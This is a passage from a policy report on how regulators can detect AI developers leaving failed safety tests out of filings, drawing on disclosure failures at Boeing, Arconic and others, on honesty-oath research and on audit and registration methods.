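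The training group did not learn how widely MCAS could operate until after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Even then the colleague, who had become chief technical pilot, told the FAA that he had not known of the change, but the two men's saved messages showed that both had. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS.

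Boeing could truthfully have certified that it had disclosed the change to the FAA, even though it had not told all the FAA officials who relied on the company. Candour attestations therefore need to specify who received the information, especially where several officials rely on the same company. An AI developer might similarly tell a government's security testers about a weakness without telling the office that approves its safety case.

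The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial or a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but deferred prosecution in return for payments of $2.51 billion and improvements in compliance. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December.

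Prosecutors reached a new agreement with Boeing in May 2025 and asked to drop the charge. They argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Boeing agreed to pay a further $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Insurance Journal, 2026), but he concluded that he had no authority to refuse and dismissed the case in November 2025. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May, and its decision took effect on 18 June (Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*).

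### Grenfell Tower and the full testing history

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. A public inquiry blamed decades of government failure, a slapdash construction culture and the dishonesty of product manufacturers, according to Housing Today's 2024 article *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*.

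Arconic made the cladding panels used on Grenfell Tower, which had a combustible plastic core. Fabricators folded the panels into box-like "cassettes" for the tower. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* found that from 2005 Arconic concealed how dangerous the panels were in that form. From 2008 it sold the panels in Britain with the support of a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, a certification body. In April 2014 it sent a copy of the certificate to Harley, the cladding installer, specifically to support using the panels on the tower. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large fire test in 2014 after adding fire-resistant boards in critical places, and did not tell customers about the boards.

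Arconic's concealment lasted about 12 years. It came to light because the Inquiry, which had legal powers to compel evidence, examined the manufacturers' internal records and questioned their staff. The Inquiry could not impose a sanction because it had no power to decide civil or criminal liability.

Its fourteenth recommendation is the closest thing in these six cases to a rule against choosing only favourable tests. It has three parts:

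- Each certificate should include copies of all the test results that support it.
- Manufacturers should have to give the regulator the product's "full testing history" and inform it of any material circumstances that may affect performance.
- The law should require manufacturers to supply, on request, all test results that support their claims about fire performance.

The first and third parts cover only favourable evidence, such as the eight successful red-team exercises in the invented example. The second part would also cover the two failures and the faulty pilot. It would leave the manufacturer little room to decide that a test didn't count, but it would still need to define when a modified product starts a new testing history. AI developers would face the same problem whenever they updated a model.

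The British government accepted the recommendation "in principle", and its *Progress report September 2026* (2026) commits it to giving the national regulator powers to require disclosure of any testing information the regulator considers necessary. This is weaker than the duty the Inquiry proposed, because an official who doesn't suspect that a test took place may never ask for the result. Officials could avoid this by routinely asking every applicant for its complete testing history.

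The Inquiry also wanted the regulator to assess products and issue the certificates itself. Ministers refused, saying this would give the regulator a conflict of interest, and decided that the regulator would police commercial certifiers instead, The Construction Index reported. In February 2026 the government published a white paper on construction products, and consultation on it closed in May. By September the government was still considering the responses, and it planned to legislate for a general safety requirement "when Parliamentary time allows". More than nine years after the fire, manufacturers still had no new duty to hand over their full testing histories.

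### Who found the omissions

| Case | How long hidden | Who found it, and how | What the company had stated | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBT | Several years, until 1976 | FDA investigator, who doubted a study report and followed it up | False study results | Three officials convicted |
| DuPont and C8 | About 20 years | Plaintiffs' lawyer, from internal documents | Nothing; it left reports unsent | $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million of projects |
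| GSK and Avandia | Up to six years | Not established by the plea | Nothing in the charge; it left data unreported | Guilty plea, within a $3 billion settlement |
| VW diesels | About six years | Independent researchers, by testing cars on the road | Certification applications that left out the software | Guilty pleas, $4.3 billion in penalties |
| Boeing 737 MAX | About two years | FAA, after a fatal crash; saved messages proved who knew | Briefings and emails that left out the change | $2.51 billion agreement, then $1.1 billion more; no conviction |
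| Arconic and Grenfell Tower | About 12 years | Public inquiry after a fatal fire, from internal records and testimony | Another body's certificate, which it passed on | None from the Inquiry, which lacked the power |

The IBT case is the only one in which the discovery is known to have started with a regulator's own reading of a study, and that was partly chance, because Gross's aide happened to pull out that study. In two cases, nobody outside the company understood what it had left out until people had died. A regulator approving AI systems would want to find such omissions before anyone is harmed.

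No employee's report is known to have started the discovery in any of the six cases, although the whistleblower at Syntex may have made the FDA more suspicious of that company's files. Famous cases probably underrepresent insiders who speak up, because an employee who reports a missing test early may prevent the disaster that would have made the case famous.

Employees unintentionally supplied much of the proof by writing things down. Without the saved messages between Boeing's pilots, the company could have blamed a misunderstanding between two departments. VW was convicted of a separate felony for destroying documents, but some of the evidence in them may be lost for good. A regulator therefore has reason to care how long applicants keep test logs and messages, as well as what they file.

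### Did a signed statement help to prove fault?

None of the six cases directly tests a candour attestation, because no official had certified to the regulator that the company had disclosed everything adverse. In only some of them, though, had the company made a specific written statement that somebody could later show to be false.

VW's applications described its cars, and the certificates covered only cars that matched the description. The government could therefore allege that VW had sold cars designed differently from what it stated in its applications, as the Congressional Research Service notes. It could support this by examining the cars, without having to argue about what VW's silence implied. IBT's officials had also produced documents with specific false content, and prosecutors won convictions for false statements against two of them.

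The EPA had no attestation from DuPont that its disclosures were complete. All the agency's charges concerned information that DuPont had not sent, and the company could reply that it had read the reporting rule differently. An annual certificate that it had reported all health and exposure findings on C8 would have weakened that defence, provided the certificate defined "findings" clearly enough to include what DuPont knew about its own workers. GSK did plead guilty over its failure to report, but only to a misdemeanour.

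Boeing's admitted deception consisted of a briefing, some conversations and a few emails. Prosecutors had to show what two Boeing pilots knew and intended, and they worried about losing at trial even with the messages and the company's admissions. A signed statement to the training group that MCAS operated only in high-speed turns, with a duty to correct it, would have given prosecutors something simpler to prove. But the pilots believed that description when Boeing gave it in 2015, so a statement signed then would have been an honest mistake. It would have helped only if someone had to confirm it again before the FAA published its report.

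Arconic relied on a certificate issued by another organisation, so the installer saw an independent approval and Arconic did not have to vouch for the completeness of the evidence behind it. A regulator that accepts an outside evaluator's report on an AI model could face the same problem if the developer chose what the evaluator saw.

The heavier sanctions against VW cannot be credited to its filings alone, because its deception was more deliberate than most and affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and VW destroyed evidence. Six cases are too few to separate these causes. They are consistent with the narrower claim that specific written statements make fault easier to prove, which also follows from how the law against false statements works.

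The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) requires Boeing to promptly report any evidence or allegation that its staff have defrauded a regulator or an airline customer. Boeing's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the company has met its disclosure obligations, but only once, within 30 days of the end of the agreement's two-year term. The agreement treats the certificate as a material statement to the government under the federal law against false statements, so Boeing could not later argue that an error in it was unimportant. The certificate covers reports of fraud, not adverse safety information. An engineer who found another unreported change to the flight controls would have to recognise it as possible fraud before the agreement required Boeing to report it.

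## Do people disclose more when they have to sign?

In most experiments, people who promise to be honest lie less than people who don't, but the effect is small, varies with the wording and sometimes disappears. It is harder to tell whether executives disclose more when they have to sign, because the laws that require their signatures usually also bring in audits, internal checks and penalties.

### Honesty oaths

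The largest experiment, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025), compared 21 wordings of an oath with no oath. Its 21,506 participants, recruited in the UK and the US through the paid research site Prolific, sorted odd and even numbers against the clock, earned 49p on average, and then reported their earnings. The researchers took 35% of the reported amount as a "tax" and gave it to the Red Cross. There was no penalty for reporting too little.

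People who took no oath declared 82.3% of their earnings on average, and people who took one declared 86.2%. Ten of the 21 oaths produced a statistically significant improvement, of between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The 2024 preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, gives the results for each wording, including these:

| Oath | Share of earnings declared | People who underreported |
|---|---|---|
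| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to "provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain promise, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Plain promise, made to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

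The most effective oath named the exact act in which people might cheat, while appeals to honour, trust and character did little. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the study, concluded in Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* that promises should be clear and that subtle hints are not enough. However, no wording was significantly better than the plain promise after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is only suggestive.

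A regulator should test its wording before adopting it, because experts are bad at predicting what will work. The researchers who designed the oaths forecast how each would perform, and their ranking had almost no correlation with the results (r = 0.07). Timing made a small difference. People who took the oath just before reporting declared 87.4% of their earnings, compared with 85.0% for people who took it before the sorting task. On average, retyping an oath worked no better than ticking a box, but the oath that named the act raised compliance by 12.6 points when people retyped it and by 5.0 points when they ticked a box.

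Evading the whole tax in this game earned a typical participant about 17p. *Imagine you could lie for $100* (Folkestad, 2025) describes experiments in Norway and the United States with more at stake. More than 7,000 people thought of a number, rolled a die and won about $100 if they said the two matched. About one in four lied. Asking people to promise to tell the truth cut lying by 25%, but a message that assumed they had promised had no effect. *Honesty pledges* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2023) found that pledges mostly failed when people only had to read and accept them, and worked better when people copied them out. An executive who signs a standard paragraph at the end of a long filing may give it no more thought than participants who only had to read and accept a pledge.

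In the small study *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath reduced the share of dishonest messages that future managers sent in a game from 56% to 41%, though the statistical evidence for the overall drop was weak. Selfish lies, which gained the sender money at the receiver's expense, fell by more than half.

*Collective Honesty?* (2021) tested pairs of German students who reported a joint score. Without a signature, 7 of 21 pairs overstated their scores, but only 1 of 21 did so after signing a declaration that their report was complete and truthful. This is encouraging, because teams write safety cases and their members can blame each other. But if one more of the pairs that signed had overstated its score, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

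Other experiments found smaller effects or none. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, and in one of its studies the oath made people less honest. The paper cites a review of 124 results in which the average effect was 0.27 standard deviations, but fell to as little as 0.14 after a correction for unpublished failures. In one exam, students who signed a declaration cheated more than those who didn't, possibly because the declaration suggested that cheating was common.

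### The form with the signature at the top

A 2012 paper by Shu and colleagues claimed that people reported more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, instead of at the bottom. For several years, this seemed to offer governments a free way to make people more honest. In theory, signing first made people think about ethics before they had a chance to cheat. The evidence came from two laboratory experiments with 161 people in total and a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported how far they had driven.

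Later experiments found no such effect. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six studies with 5,794 people, including a repeat of one of the original experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101. Five of the seven researchers had also written the original paper. The team published the insurer's data, which showed that the two groups of customers already differed in average mileage by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began.

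Other researchers then examined those data, and Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect research, concluded that someone had fabricated them (*Clusterfake*). The journal retracted the paper in September 2021 (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*). Data Colada later alleged that one of the laboratory experiments also contained fabricated data (*Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud*, Behavioral Scientist).

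Kristal and colleagues compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom and made no claim about signing versus not signing, so the retraction does not show that signatures are useless. But a regulator should not expect more candour from moving the signature box.

Field trials with real forms have given mixed results. In the most impressive trial, the UK tax authority, HMRC, had businesses declare before completing a VAT return that their information would be "correct and complete to the best of my knowledge and belief". Peer and colleagues report HMRC's claim that the year-long randomised trial brought in an extra £200 million from 1.5 million customers, or about £133 each, for a one-off cost of £8,000. The declaration also warned of penalties and prosecution, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the promise from that of the warning.

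Adding a pledge to the form that American government vendors used to report their sales raised the median reported amount by $445. A pledge on Guatemala's tax website had no effect, perhaps because it appeared in a pop-up box that checked whether users were human. A large Nordic insurer tested honesty messages, including a signature at the start of the form, on 5,704 customers making claims. None significantly reduced the signs of fraud, though customers who saw them wrote longer descriptions of their losses.

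Peer and colleagues see mostly positive evidence in this literature. Their paper had not been peer-reviewed, and two of its four authors, Mazar and Ariely, also co-wrote the retracted paper.

### What small lies can show about a company's filing

Most of these experiments are a poor model of a safety case because the person who signs also knows the truth. A participant who earned 49p and reported 20p knew the report was false, but a chief executive may sign a safety case without ever having heard of the two failed red-team exercises.

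The lies also differ, because participants stated a wrong number, whereas an applicant leaves out a document and its staff can tell themselves that it was unimportant. This ambiguity might make a precise promise more useful by removing that excuse. It might also make a vague promise useless, because staff who believe that the exercises were unrealistic can sign "this submission is honest" with a clear conscience.

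People in the experiments decided alone and within minutes, but a company has lawyers, deadlines and months to develop a justification. A company may also value approval at tens of millions of dollars. The $100 experiments suggest that promises can hold at higher stakes, but they give no reason to think a promise would hold at $50 million.

The invented figures used earlier for silent filings can illustrate how much an oath might help a regulator. Suppose developers hide a quarter of their bad results, and an attestation works as well as the best oath, which cut the share of cheats from 31.3% to 18.5%. The share of hidden results would fall to about 15%. The chance that a system with no reported bad result is dangerous would fall from 12.5% to 11.3%. That is still above the regulator's 10% limit for approval in that example, so she would still have to refuse every silent filing.

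Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the researchers in the 21-oath study, suggests in IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* that oaths may be especially useful where employees report information that is hard to verify. Red-team results fit that description, but the study did not test workplaces. Its most useful finding for attestations is that an oath should name the act. A statement such as "I have listed every red-team exercise that anyone began on this model, including those we stopped or discarded" is harder to sign falsely by accident or through self-deception than a promise of candour.

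### What executives certify under Sarbanes-Oxley

The longest experience of senior people certifying that nothing material is missing comes from company accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each American public company to sign two certificates.

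Under section 302, they certify every quarterly and annual report. Each states that, based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no false statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep its statements from misleading. They also certify that:

- they have designed controls to make sure that material information reaches them
- they have recently evaluated whether those controls work
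- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in financial controls, and about any fraud involving managers or key control staff, "whether or not material".

Section 906 adds a certificate, backed by criminal penalties, that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs it knowing that it is false faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is wilful.

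The statements about controls make up for the phrase "based on my knowledge", which is as weak a standard as the one in the medical device statement. If an officer had no system for finding out about problems, her certificate about controls is false. An AI developer's chief executive could likewise certify that every red-team result goes to a named person who compares it with the safety case. If no such person existed, she could no longer defend herself by saying she didn't know about the two failed exercises.

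### What changed when certification began

The best-known tests of certification used share prices. In June 2002, before the Act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings by 14 August. If investors learned something new from the certificates, the shares of companies that signed should have risen and those of companies that missed the deadline should have fallen.

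Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found neither effect in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*. Haslem's explanation, in a Florida State University announcement (2007), was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". But *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports that shares of companies that certified under the same order did better than expected on average. Shares in 42 American bank groups also gained between 0.3% and 0.6% more than expected on the day of certification, mainly at banks that signed early. The gains were related to how hard a bank's assets were for outsiders to judge, which suggests that a certificate is worth more when readers have few other ways to check.

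Share prices can show whether investors learned something from a signature, but not whether executives disclosed more because they had to sign. The order also covered only one round of certificates, most of them for reports that companies had already published, so it provides little evidence about attestations that applicants know they must sign when they start testing.

*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting? (2014)* found that companies whose executives certified their accounts voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings. This may be because honest companies were more willing to volunteer. If so, making every executive sign would not improve anyone's accounts, and a signature would no longer help identify honest companies.

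Indian companies offer a better comparison. Before the Companies Act 2013, they reported too many annual profits just above a round number and too few just below one, a sign that they were rounding up. The pattern disappeared once executives had to certify annual accounts, but quarterly profits, which nobody had to certify, did not improve. The signature may not be the cause, though, because the same Act also tightened the rules for auditors, who examine annual accounts far more thoroughly than quarterly ones.

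Sarbanes-Oxley presents the same problem on a larger scale. Section 404 of the Act made managers assess their financial controls every year and made outside auditors report on them, though smaller companies were later exempt from the auditors' report. The Act also created a regulator for auditors and strengthened audit committees. Investors and prosecutors were already watching companies more closely after Enron. Any of these changes could have improved companies' accounts.

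Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but changed real business decisions more, for example by cutting research spending to meet a profit target. This should worry anyone drafting an attestation, because a developer that can no longer hide bad results could similarly switch to weaker tests.

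### Prosecutions for false certificates

Prosecutors have rarely relied on the certificate alone. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. Prosecutors had his signature, but they also had to prove what he knew when he signed. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, and several testified against him. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

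Prosecutors had more success in 2017 with Brian Block, the former finance chief of the property company American Realty Capital Properties. A jury convicted him of inflating a figure that investors used to judge the company. Two of the six counts were for false certificates, but Block also faced counts of securities fraud and false filings, so he would probably have been convicted of a serious crime without the certificate counts.

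The SEC brings civil cases over certificates more often, usually as one charge among several, because it does not have to meet the criminal standard of proof. To an executive deciding whether to sign, the 20-year maximum matters much less than the chance that anyone can prove she knew. Under the deterrence condition, a severe penalty that is almost never imposed will not make withholding unprofitable.

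### Attestations with little checking

When a government accepts signed assurances and seldom checks them, companies can fall short of what they promised, as some American defence contractors did. Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements. For years, contractors mostly judged for themselves whether they complied. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a group of them and found they had not consistently met the requirements. Some did not enforce strong passwords or require a second proof of identity at login.

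From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and enter the result in a government database. MORSECORP gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's case. The original score may have been an honest mistake, but the company then left it uncorrected for 11 months, which shows why an attestation needs a duty to update.

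The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Many contractors that handle sensitive information will need an accredited outside assessor to certify them every three years, while those with less sensitive information can still assess themselves. A senior official at each company must also affirm every year that it still complies. The Pentagon thus kept the signature, but for many contractors it no longer accepts one in place of an inspection. The 2026 White House accord on AI similarly combines companies' internal controls with outside auditors.

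In 2022, after hackers had reached US government networks through SolarWinds software, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain signed statements from software producers that they followed secure development practices. The government published the form in March 2024. It required the chief executive or an authorised employee to sign and to promise to tell agencies if the statement stopped being true, but it did not require producers to attach evidence.

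OMB withdrew the software attestation requirement in January 2026, calling the process unproven and burdensome, though agencies may still use the form. Agencies had collected attestations for less than two years and had not routinely tested what producers signed, so the withdrawal does not show that attestations failed. But a regulator that never checks its attestations will struggle to answer the complaint that they are just paperwork.

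The FCA, the British financial regulator, uses personal attestations more selectively. It may ask a senior manager to confirm in writing that the firm has fixed a particular problem by a particular date. In 2014 it explained that some attestations are undertakings to act or to notify the FCA of changes, while others certify that the firm has acted. For more serious problems, it may expect the firm to verify the fix first, for example through internal audit. Like the best-performing oath, such a request names the act. However, the FCA must already know about the problem to make the request, so this approach cannot reveal unknown omissions.

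British regulators can also penalise a manager for accepting someone else's assurance too easily. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's confirmation that it was ready without making sure TSB had tested that claim sufficiently. A signatory who accepts a contractor's word that its red-team reports are complete would take a similar risk.

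### Where the effect comes from

No study has compared signatures, personal liability, internal certificates and outside checks within the same group of companies, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgement. Signatures have the best experimental evidence, which shows a small effect on people who know the truth and stand to gain little by lying. Liability probably adds something. In online experiments, a pledge alone cut cheating by up to 33%, and a pledge combined with a fine cut it by up to 50%, though the participants came from different countries and the figures are not strictly comparable. But in another cheating game, neither a declaration that mentioned sanctions nor one that mentioned ethics had any effect.

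Internal certificates help a signatory find out what her colleagues know, an effect the experiments did not test. Before signing under Sarbanes-Oxley, many chief executives require the heads of their divisions to certify their own parts of the accounts, and those managers may ask the same of their staff. In the invented example, the head of testing would certify a list of all the exercises, and each contractor would certify its own. Either the chief executive would learn of the two failures or somebody who knew about them would have signed a false list. The signed lists would make it easier to prove who knew, which was the difficulty in Scrushy's case. However, staff may treat these certificates as another form to complete, or executives may use them to shift blame.

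The effect of outside checks is clearest in the defence case, where a single consultant changed a contractor's score by 246 points. Outside checks also make a signed statement more reliable before anyone inspects it, because an applicant that expects a reviewer to compare its list of tests with its computer logs has a practical reason to get the list right.

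## How can a regulator check that nothing was left out?

A regulator can check a statement by comparing it with what it describes, as the outside consultant did when re-scoring MORSECORP's computer security. When something has been left out, there is no statement to compare, so she needs a list of what exists that the applicant did not compile for her. A developer that leaves two failed red-team exercises out of its safety case will also leave them out of any inventory it writes to go with it.

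Regulators can get such lists from registers, from records that companies keep for their own purposes, from other agencies, and from the people who did the work. None of these is complete, and some are expensive.

### Which way to check, and how many records

Suppose the regulator visits the developer in the invented example and compares its safety case with its computer logs. If she picks reports from the filing and looks for the matching runs in the logs, she may catch a reported test that never took place, but she cannot catch an unreported one, because she only looks up tests that the developer reported. To find the two failures, she has to pick runs from the logs and look for each one in the filing. Auditors of company accounts make the same distinction between checking that the recorded items exist and checking that the record is complete.

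A regulator will rarely have time to trace every run. If a share p of the records is missing from the filing, a random sample of n from all the records includes at least one missing record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 5% are missing, a sample of 60 includes at least one 95% of the time. If one record in 1,000 is missing, a sample of that size includes a missing record only 6% of the time.

| Share of records missing from the filing | Sample of 60 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
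|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 95% |

A developer that wants to hide bad results is more likely to be in the bottom row, because it would hide two runs out of 2,000 rather than 100. If tracing one run takes 20 minutes, a sample of 60 takes 20 hours and a sample of 3,000 takes 1,000 hours. A clean sample of 60 is therefore good evidence that the developer keeps its files in order, but very weak evidence that it has hidden nothing.

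The regulator can do much better by focusing her sample on the runs most likely to matter. Suppose serious red-team exercises use far more computing time than routine checks, and both hidden runs are among the 100 largest of the 2,000. If she samples 60 of those 100 at random, she has an 84% chance of finding at least one of the two, for the same 20 hours' work. She could also start with runs that somebody stopped early or relabelled afterwards, which would lead her to the faulty pilot. The developer should not know her selection rule in advance, or it could split a large exercise into many small ones.

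### Registering tests before anyone runs them

The European Union requires companies to create such a list as they go along. Since 27 March 2021, a company that wants EU approval for a pesticide, a food additive or a similar product has had to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of each study it commissions to support its application. The notice gives the study's title and scope, the laboratory, the start date and the expected completion date, according to FoodChain ID, a company that advises food businesses on regulation. Laboratories in the EU must notify their studies too. When the application arrives, officials compare it with the database of notifications and ask the company to justify any study that was not notified, according to EFSA training slides. Under EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023), a pesticide applicant must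 also submit every relevant study it notified or justify leaving it out.

The laboratory's notice matters most because the applicant does not control it. To hide a study, a company would have to persuade the laboratory to break the law as well.

EFSA (2024) counted 26,473 notified studies between March 2021 and November 2024, roughly 600 a month, and 1,077 applications in the same period. Breaking the notification rules can end an application, which is a severe sanction for an applicant in a hurry. NutraIngredients (2023) examined ten applications for novel foods that ended for this reason. Six contained studies that the company had notified only after they began, and three contained studies it had not notified at all. The tenth had several faults, including a notified study that was missing from the file, and was the only one with the kind of omission that a register is best placed to catch.

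A company that can register a study after it has started can wait to see how the study is going. This is a reason to end an application over a late form, even if that may seem harsh. The European Ombudsman's inquiry *How the European Commission and the European Food Safety Authority apply procedural* (2024) considered a complaint about the consequences of late notification and closed in December 2024 with no finding of maladministration by EFSA.

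A study can stay off the register if the company doesn't admit it is for an application. CLE (2022), which represents European pesticide companies, pointed out that a company may commission a study with no plan to sell in the EU, then change its strategy and notify the study late. That is a reasonable excuse, but a company could also use it after running an unregistered trial and registering only the repeat. The developer in the invented example could likewise describe its faulty pilot as a check of the test server. A rule for AI should therefore depend on what a test measures, such as whether a model will give instructions for making a pathogen, not on why the developer ran it.

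The form takes little work to fill in, but AI developers run automated tests in very large numbers, and a register of every run would be unreadable. A regulator could require developers to register each exercise instead of each run, and only exercises on listed dangers. Registration also adds to the worry that a duty of candour discourages unusual tests, since an engineer with an odd idea would have to declare it to the government before trying it. A short grace period for exploratory work would help, but a dishonest manager could use it to hide a bad result.

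### Records kept for another reason

Where there is no register, the regulator can use records kept for another purpose. The most reliable are kept by someone who would lose something by leaving out an entry. A contractor who charges per red-team exercise will invoice for every one, including those that went badly for the client. A cloud computing company will bill for every hour of processing, whatever the result.

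Laboratories that test chemicals and drugs on animals have to keep a list of this kind. The FDA introduced good-laboratory-practice rules in 1978, after it found faked and careless work at IBT and other laboratories. The rules require each laboratory's quality assurance unit to keep a master schedule of all the laboratory's studies, indexed by the substance tested. An inspector can look up a substance and ask the applicant for any study she has not seen.

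Reconciling a filing with invoices and logs catches unreported tests that left a trace. It misses a test on a machine the inspector doesn't know about, and it may also miss a cheap test, such as an employee spending an afternoon typing questions into the public version of the model. It cannot reveal a doubt that never led to a test, such as an engineer's opinion that the exercises were too easy. The main drawbacks are that it requires skilled staff and is intrusive. An AI developer's logs may contain trade secrets or users' private conversations, so the developer has legitimate reasons to object to a regulator copying all of them. Having an inspector read the logs on the developer's premises and take away only the identifiers of unreported runs would meet most of these objections.

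Somebody may also have deleted logs. If the system numbers every run automatically, a gap in the numbers shows that a record is missing, but not what it contained.

### Estimating what neither list contains

A regulator can use two incomplete lists of tests to estimate how many tests are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

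Suppose the applicant lists 40 tests, a second source such as a contractor's invoices lists 30, and 24 tests appear on both. The applicant's list contains 24 of the second source's 30 tests, or 80%. If it contains 80% of all tests, then 40 is 80% of the total, and about 50 tests exist:

total ≈ (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

So about 10 tests are missing from the filing. The regulator can name six of them because they are on the second list. The other four or so are on neither list, and she infers them only from the arithmetic. The estimate is rough. The true total cannot be below the 46 different tests she has already seen, and by chance alone it could be as high as about 55.

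The calculation assumes that a test missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. An applicant that conceals tests will break this assumption. Suppose 60 tests exist, and the applicant kept 10 of them off both lists by running them on a private machine and paying nobody. The regulator would still see 40 tests in the filing, 30 on the second list and 24 on both, and would still estimate a total of 50. She would think the filing lacked 10 tests when it lacked 20. Hiding tests from both lists makes the estimate too low because it removes the tests that would have shown how incomplete the lists are.

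Matching errors can also push the estimate up. If four of the 24 shared tests have different names on the two lists and she fails to match them, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 60. She should therefore treat the result as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of concealment.

*Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) compared what companies had submitted to US and EU regulators about whether pesticides harm the developing brain. Of 35 studies submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency for which the corresponding EU files were available, companies had not disclosed nine (26%) to the EU authorities. For seven of the nine, the paper identified an actual or potential effect on regulation. EU law has long required a full report of the studies conducted, or an acceptable justification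 for leaving one out.

The comparison began with a single case. *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) described a 2001 study in which a form of the weedkiller glyphosate affected the movement of rats' offspring. One of the companies now seeking renewed EU approval for glyphosate sponsored the study, though the application does not cover that form.

The 26% probably understates the share of studies that companies withhold. Companies supplied both sets of files, so a study withheld from both American and European regulators would not appear in either. The figure is also based on only 35 studies, all of one type. It does not show why companies left studies out, and a few omissions may have been oversights. But in every case the company had a legal duty to submit a complete file, and the European authorities could have found the omissions by asking American regulators.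 Mie and Rudén recommend that EU authorities do this routinely, and also check applications against the lists of studies that laboratories keep.

### Raw data and inspections of those who produced it

A regulator may have a report but not everything behind it. The FDA asks drug companies for data on individual patients, and its own statisticians re-run the main analyses. Companies must also submit the full case record of every patient who died during a trial or left it because of a side effect, so that reviewers can judge for themselves whether the drug was responsible.

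An AI developer could similarly hand over every transcript from its eight reported exercises, including attempts it had excluded. A reviewer might find that the attackers obtained half of a recipe and that the developer counted this as a success for its safeguards. Re-analysis detects selective reporting within a study, but it needs specialists. It cannot detect the omission of a whole study, because the file contains no transcripts from the two missing exercises, and it will not detect competent fabrication.

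Inspectors can compare the data with the original records where the study took place. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* counts 1,076 inspections of research and safety reporting that the agency finished classifying in that year. The main types were:

| Who or what the FDA inspected | Inspections | No action needed | Voluntary correction | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
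| Doctors running clinical trials | 609 | 484 | 110 | 15 |
| Studies comparing how drugs reach the blood | 137 | 73 | 63 | 1 |
| Trial sponsors and their contractors | 99 | 83 | 15 | 1 |
| Companies' reporting of side effects after approval | 77 | 61 | 16 | 0 |
| Laboratories under good-laboratory-practice rules | 44 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

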